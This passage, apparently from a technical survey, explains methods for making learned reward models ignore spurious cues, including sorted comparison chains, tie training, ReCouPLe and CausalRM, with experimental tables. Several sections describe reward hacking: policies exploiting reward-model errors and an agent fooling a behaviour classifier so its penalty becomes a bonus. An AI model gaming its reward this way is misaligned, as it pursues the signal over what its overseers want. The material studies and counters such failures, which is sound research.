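Once IMPEC has placed a recording, it can work out the recording's relation to every other member of the chain. If a chain contains 15 recordings in order, repeatedly comparing a new recording with the middle of the remaining range takes at most four questions, and the result implies 15 labels. The extra labels follow from the person's answers, so they contain no new information about preferences, but they make the order explicit to the network. On the Lava-Position task, 600 questions produced 791 distinct labels with IMPEC and 594 with random pairs.

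The table compares IMPEC with the standard method on the six grid-world tasks described earlier. Both methods used the same number of questions. Each return is a mean over five runs, with its standard deviation. The p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if IMPEC were no better.

| Task | Standard method | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 18.13 ± 2.15 | 0.10 |
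| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 11.78 ± 2.82 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 17.65 ± 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 7.21 ± 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.67 ± 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Fetch | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 11.52 ± 1.17 | 0.26 |

The mean return in Lava doubled, but with only five runs and a large spread, the statistical support is weak. Only the gain on Lava-Position would pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05. In Go to Door, IMPEC barely helped. The smaller spread on the first three tasks suggests that IMPEC mainly helps by preventing complete failures, in which the agent pursues the planted cue.

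A larger test with 25 runs per method also favoured IMPEC, which failed in two runs, while the standard method failed in six. A version that chose informative pairs but did not rank them also failed in six, so selection alone brought no benefit. A version that ranked randomly chosen recordings failed in four. The differences are only a few runs each, but they suggest that selection and ranking work better together.

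IMPEC is vulnerable to wrong answers. Suppose the new recording is better than all 15 in the chain, but the person mistakenly ranks it below the middle one. Even if every later answer is right, the recording ends up ninth, and eight of the 15 implied labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues kept the noise low in their tests and name this sensitivity as a limitation. IMPEC also can't separate the cue from the goal if the two always go together in the recordings.

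### Adding pairs that are equally good

A designer who suspects that a particular cue is spurious can add pairs that differ only in that cue and record them as ties. In the box example, one such pair is a large red box and a large blue one. The person has no preference between them, and any difference in the model's scores must come from colour. Moya and colleagues call this *tie training*.

Let $m$ be the difference between the scores the model gives to the two options. With half a vote for each, the loss on the pair is

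$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\right], \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

and its slope with respect to $m$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(m/2)$. A reward model with weights of 2 on size and 2 on colour scores the red box 2 higher, so the slope is 0.38 and training lowers the colour weight. It leaves the size weight alone, because both boxes are large. The ordinary pairs then raise the size weight to make up the difference. A model with weights of 4 and 0 gives both boxes the same score, and the tie has no effect on it.

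The earlier formula for the weight on a spurious feature shows how much ties can achieve. Suppose there are $\lambda$ ties for every ordinary comparison, and let $q_t$ be the average squared difference in the spurious feature between tied options. The ties favour neither option and do not differ in the causal feature, so they change only one term:

$$w_s = \frac{2\,(q_{cc}\, m_s - q_{cs}\, m_c)}{q_{cc}\,(q_{ss} + \lambda q_t) - q_{cs}^2}.$$

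In the earlier example with uncorrelated features, $w_s$ was 0.4. With $q_t = 1$, one tie per comparison halves it to 0.2, and three ties per comparison reduce it to 0.1. The causal weight stays at 0.4. In this approximation, ties shrink the spurious weight but never reduce it to zero.

Training on many ties takes computation, and some ties have little effect, so in *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues examine which ones to use. They first train a model on ordinary comparisons, then create ties by pairing preferred answers with copies whose spurious features have been changed. The most exact way to rank these ties is to estimate how much each would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features, but this takes a lot of computation because it involves calculating how the whole model would adjust. A much faster method is to score both answers in each tie and keep the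 ties whose scores differ most. They prove that, on average, this is the best ranking among those that use only score differences, if the spurious differences between tied options follow a suitable bell-shaped distribution.

The researchers tested both methods by training a small Llama model directly on comparisons. In one task, the model recommended one of two hotels. A hotel's real value depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven irrelevant details were correlated with value in the training data. In the other task, the safe answer to a prompt usually contained more emojis. The table shows accuracy after they reversed these correlations.

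| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest score differences |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Choosing ties by score difference worked about as well as the compute-heavy estimate on hotels and better on emojis. Accuracy was higher with 300 selected ties on hotels, or 500 on emojis, than with 750 random ones. The advantage disappeared as the selection approached the full set of candidates.

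These tests favoured the method because the researchers knew the cues and could alter them without changing an answer's value. With real answers, someone has to judge that two options are equally good. If that judgement is wrong, a good reward model will rightly give the options different scores. Choosing the ties with the largest score differences would then tend to pick pairs wrongly judged equal, and training on them would suppress a real cause.

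Judging ties carefully reduces this risk, but the method is limited by the quality of those judgements. In the discussion below *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the reader who gave the example of at-a-glance labels extends it with a careful evaluation that correlates at 0.95 with real quality. Carefully judged ties would make the model rely less on quick impressions. One of the researchers agrees, but adds that ties can't improve the model beyond the careful evaluation.

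How the loss handles ties also matters. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) that give a tie its own probability instead of counting it as half a vote for each option. On translation and summarisation, training on tied pairs reduced performance with standard DPO but not with these versions.

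### Changing what the reward model receives

Removing irrelevant inputs requires no extra comparisons. In the experiments by Tien and colleagues described earlier, it helped on Reacher but not on Feeding. Removing them is harder with images, where colour and shape are not separate inputs.

Adding an input can help when the model lacks a cause or can't work out a complicated one. The "scratched" indicator helped in this way in Itch Scratching. For the feeding robot, the added input could be the distance between spoon and mouth, given as a single number. A negative weight on that number would be correct whether the spoon was in front of the head or behind it. Tien and colleagues did not test this, but they recommend research on how models can learn such high-level features.

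A designer who doesn't know which inputs matter can ask the person who makes the comparisons. In the box example, a single question would settle whether the choice depended on size or colour. Hwang and colleagues describe a method, Pragmatic Feature Preferences, that asks people which features are relevant to the task and then which of two options is better on each relevant feature. Someone must design the list of features in advance. Hwang and colleagues note that such methods have worked mainly in simple settings, and that a robot's camera images come with no such list.

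### Asking for the reason behind a choice

People can explain their preferences in ordinary words, without a list of features. ReCouPLe, a method Hwang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses a short reason such as "the cube is larger" to separate the part of the reward that the reason explains from the rest.

The method first turns everything into vectors of the same length. A trainable network converts a trajectory $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$. A language model whose parameters stay fixed converts the description of the task into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. The reward is

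$$r(\tau) = \phi(\tau) \cdot \theta.$$

Next, the method splits the trajectory's vector into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

The reward splits in the same way, into $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel \cdot \theta$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp \cdot \theta$, which add up to $r$.

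Take a case with two dimensions, where the reason is $\psi = (1, 0)$ and the task is $\theta = (0.8, 0.6)$.

| Option | Vector $\phi$ | Reward along the reason | Remaining reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red box | (3, 2) | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Small blue box | (1, −2) | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Difference | | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

The total difference of 4 gives the right choice a 98% probability, so an ordinary reward model would learn little more from this pair. But more than half of the difference comes from the part that the stated reason does not explain, which may well represent colour.

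ReCouPLe corrects this with additional loss terms. Let $\Delta_\parallel$ and $\Delta_\perp$ be the differences between the preferred and the rejected option in the two parts of the reward. The *reason loss* applies the usual formula to the first part alone:

$$L_{\text{reason}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta_\parallel).$$

In the example this is 0.18, and training reduces it by increasing the difference along the reason. The *consistency loss* discourages the rest of the reward from explaining the choice. Its strict version is

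$$L_{\text{eq}} = \Delta_\perp^2,$$

which is 5.76 in the example and falls to zero when both options have the same remaining reward. That reward need not itself be zero, so it can still represent things the two options share, such as the kind of movement the task requires.

People sometimes have several reasons and mention only one. A looser version of the consistency loss allows for this by requiring only that the stated reason account for more of the difference than the rest does:

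$$L_{\text{ineq}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta_\parallel - \Delta_\perp) - \log \sigma(\Delta_\parallel + \Delta_\perp).$$

The second term is the ordinary loss on the total reward. A *ratio penalty* applies when the part of the reward along the reason exceeds a set share of the total, which prevents the whole reward from collapsing into that part. Training minimises the reason loss plus weighted amounts of the ratio penalty and one of the two consistency losses.

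These formulas alone do not stop the network from representing colour along the direction of the reason. If every large box is red, the network can satisfy all the losses by treating redness as "larger". Using the same reason in several tasks protects against this. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, the larger cube was red when the task was to pick it up and blue when the task was to place it in a bin, but the reason was the same, so only size fits the reason in both tasks. The experiments did not include a version of ReCouPLe trained on a single task, which would lack this protection.

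When trained on two tasks with measurements as inputs, the strict version ordered 82.0% of Pick pairs correctly after the colours were reversed. An ordinary model ordered 54.0% correctly when trained only on Pick, and 60.0% when trained on both tasks, which is the fairer comparison. The next table gives the results with four tasks.

| Task, colours swapped | Ordinary model, one task | Ordinary model, four tasks | ReCouPLe, strict version |
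|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 54.0% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Push | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Place | 83.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Pull | 86.7% | 90.7% | 86.0% |

On Pull, a simpler method that predicts the reason as a side task beat ReCouPLe, with the highest accuracy on swapped pairs (91.3%). Yet Hwang and colleagues report that policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards had a noticeable advantage on Pull as well as Pick, so accuracy on swapped pairs did not fully predict how well the policies would perform.

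The gains were larger with camera images. In the four-task test, ReCouPLe raised accuracy on Pick from 53.3% to 96.0% and on Pull from 58.7% to 98.0%. In the coloured-background test described earlier, where the stated reasons varied from pair to pair, the looser version did better than the strict one. It ordered 79.3% of pairs correctly on one pushing task and 90.0% on another, compared with 36.7% and 22.7% for an ordinary model trained on both.

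Most of the improvement seems to come from the consistency loss. Without it, average accuracy on the two-task test fell from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the ordinary model's 71%. Training a model to recognise the reason for a choice is therefore not enough, because the model must also avoid using other differences to explain that choice.

Giving a reason takes longer than pressing a button, but people may not need to give one for every pair. Accuracy on Pick was 78.3% when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. Accuracy rose with more data, from 73.3% with 200 comparisons per task to 91.3% with 2,000. Using 16 phrasings of the reason instead of one standard phrasing raised accuracy slightly, to 86.7%.

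Programs generated all the labels and reasons. In the cube tasks, the reason was always correct and always concerned size, which also appeared in the task description. In the other tasks, the program chose a reason at random, with higher odds for those that contributed more to the difference in true reward. Real people may give a reason that is vague or incomplete, or that did not determine their choice. If someone credits a robot's speed when they liked its smooth movement, ReCouPLe will reinforce the wrong feature. Hwang and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real robots.

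### Separating useful information inside the model

Tie training requires the designer to name a cue, and ReCouPLe requires people to name a cause. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model intended to require neither. CausalRM splits a language model's internal representation of an answer into two sets of numbers, which the paper labels causal and non-causal, and the reward depends only on the causal set.

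Three other parts of the training affect how information is divided between the causal and non-causal sets. A penalty limits how much information the causal set can hold. A second network learns to reconstruct the original representation from both sets together, so that neither becomes empty. A third network learns to predict people's choices from the non-causal set, while the main model learns to make this impossible.

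This last step removes from the non-causal set anything that predicts people's choices, even if it isn't a cause. In the box data, colour predicts the choice perfectly, so training would push colour out of the non-causal set and could push it into the causal one. Nothing in the objective identifies causes, though the limit on information may help by discouraging the model from storing a weak cue that adds little to a better one.

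CausalRM nevertheless outperformed a standard reward model. On mathematics problems from sources not used in training, it ordered 85.6% of pairs correctly, against 83.0% for the standard model. A language model trained on CausalRM's rewards solved 89.6% of such problems, against 83.1% for one trained on the standard model's. The researchers also planted a cue by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. When this phrase no longer indicated the better answer, training with it lowered the standard model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

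A rival model, InfoRM, limits information in a similar way but does not split it. It lost only 4.0 points in the planted-phrase test, so limiting information may account for much of CausalRM's robustness there. But after policy training with InfoRM, the language model solved only 48.0% of problems from the familiar sources, down from 66.9%, even though InfoRM's accuracy on pairs was within 2 points of the standard model's. Resistance to one planted cue is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise.

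### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble of reward models can show where the comparisons leave the reward uncertain. Suppose three models trained on the box data have learned weights on size and colour of (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4). For a large blue box and a small red one, the large box's score minus the small box's is 4, 0 and −4 in the three models. The average difference is 0, so the ensemble favours neither box, and the wide spread shows that people should compare this pair.

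This protection depends on the models making different mistakes. If all three start from similar weights and receive the same inputs, they may all learn (2, 2), or all favour colour because the software records it on a larger scale. Their agreement is then no evidence that they are right. Averaging removed the failures in McKinney and colleagues' grid world, where the single networks probably erred in different ways. For language models, the evidence is more qualified. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), whom Yang and colleagues cite, state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

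### Penalising departures from familiar behaviour

Since a reward model is least reliable far from its training data, a natural idea is to make the agent pay for going there. Tien and colleagues tried this with the kind of classifier they had used to measure distribution shift. The agent then received

$$\hat r(x) - \lambda\, \ell(x),$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the logarithm of the classifier's odds that the step came from the policy. The researchers trained the classifier in advance, kept it fixed, and tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10.

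The penalty did not help at any strength, and performance became even worse. Tien and colleagues explain that the classifier gave the agent something else to exploit. It had learned to recognise one policy's behaviour, such as a particular way of spinning, and its output for a new kind of behaviour could be almost anything. If it wrongly classifies a strange movement as recorded behaviour, $\ell(x)$ is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. Updating the classifier during training might prevent this, but the researchers did not test it.

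Even a perfect penalty would have had a drawback in these experiments. The recordings were full of random actions, so staying close to them would partly have meant staying close to clumsy movements.

Such penalties can still work. Language models usually train with a KL penalty too, and Stiennon and colleagues' summaries improved when it was strong and deteriorated when it was weak. The program can calculate this penalty directly from the probabilities that the new and original models assign to an answer, so the agent has no separate classifier to fool. It also makes sense to stay close to the original model because it is already competent, whereas a robot learning a new task from scratch has no such starting point. In both cases, the penalty limits how far an agent can exploit a faulty reward but leaves the fault in place, and it also limits how much the agent can improve.

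### Matching the remedy to the cause

None of these methods helps when people consistently mislabel behaviour because they misjudge what they see, as with the gripper that only appeared to grasp an object. Those people need a better view of the behaviour or clearer instructions. The table lists a remedy for each of the other causes and what can make that remedy fail.

| Cause of the fault | Remedy | What it requires | When it fails |
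|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches behaviour that nobody has compared | Online comparisons | People available throughout training | The reward model does not learn enough from the corrections |
| The recordings contain informative cases that random pairs rarely use | IMPEC's sorted chain | Consistent answers | One wrong answer creates many wrong labels, or no recording separates cue from goal |
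| A known cue accompanies quality | Tied pairs that differ in the cue | A way to change the cue and nothing else | The options were not really equal, or the harmful cue is a different one |
| The model uses an irrelevant input | Remove the input | Knowledge of what is irrelevant | The model misuses a relevant input |
| The model lacks a cause, or can't work out a complicated one | Add a sensor or a high-level feature | Someone who can measure or define it | The definition is as hard to write as the reward |
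| The same choices fit several features | Ask which features matter, or ask for reasons and use ReCouPLe | More effort per comparison, and reasons that apply across varied tasks | The stated reason is wrong or incomplete |
| The model stores cues that nobody has named | CausalRM's split representation | Extra networks and settings to tune | The cue predicts choices as well as the cause does |
| The comparisons leave the reward uncertain in some situations | Ensemble of reward models | Several times the computation | All the models share the same bias |
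| Policy training exploits errors far from the data | Penalty for departing from a competent policy | A good starting policy and a penalty that the agent can't exploit | The agent fools the classifier, or the starting behaviour is poor |
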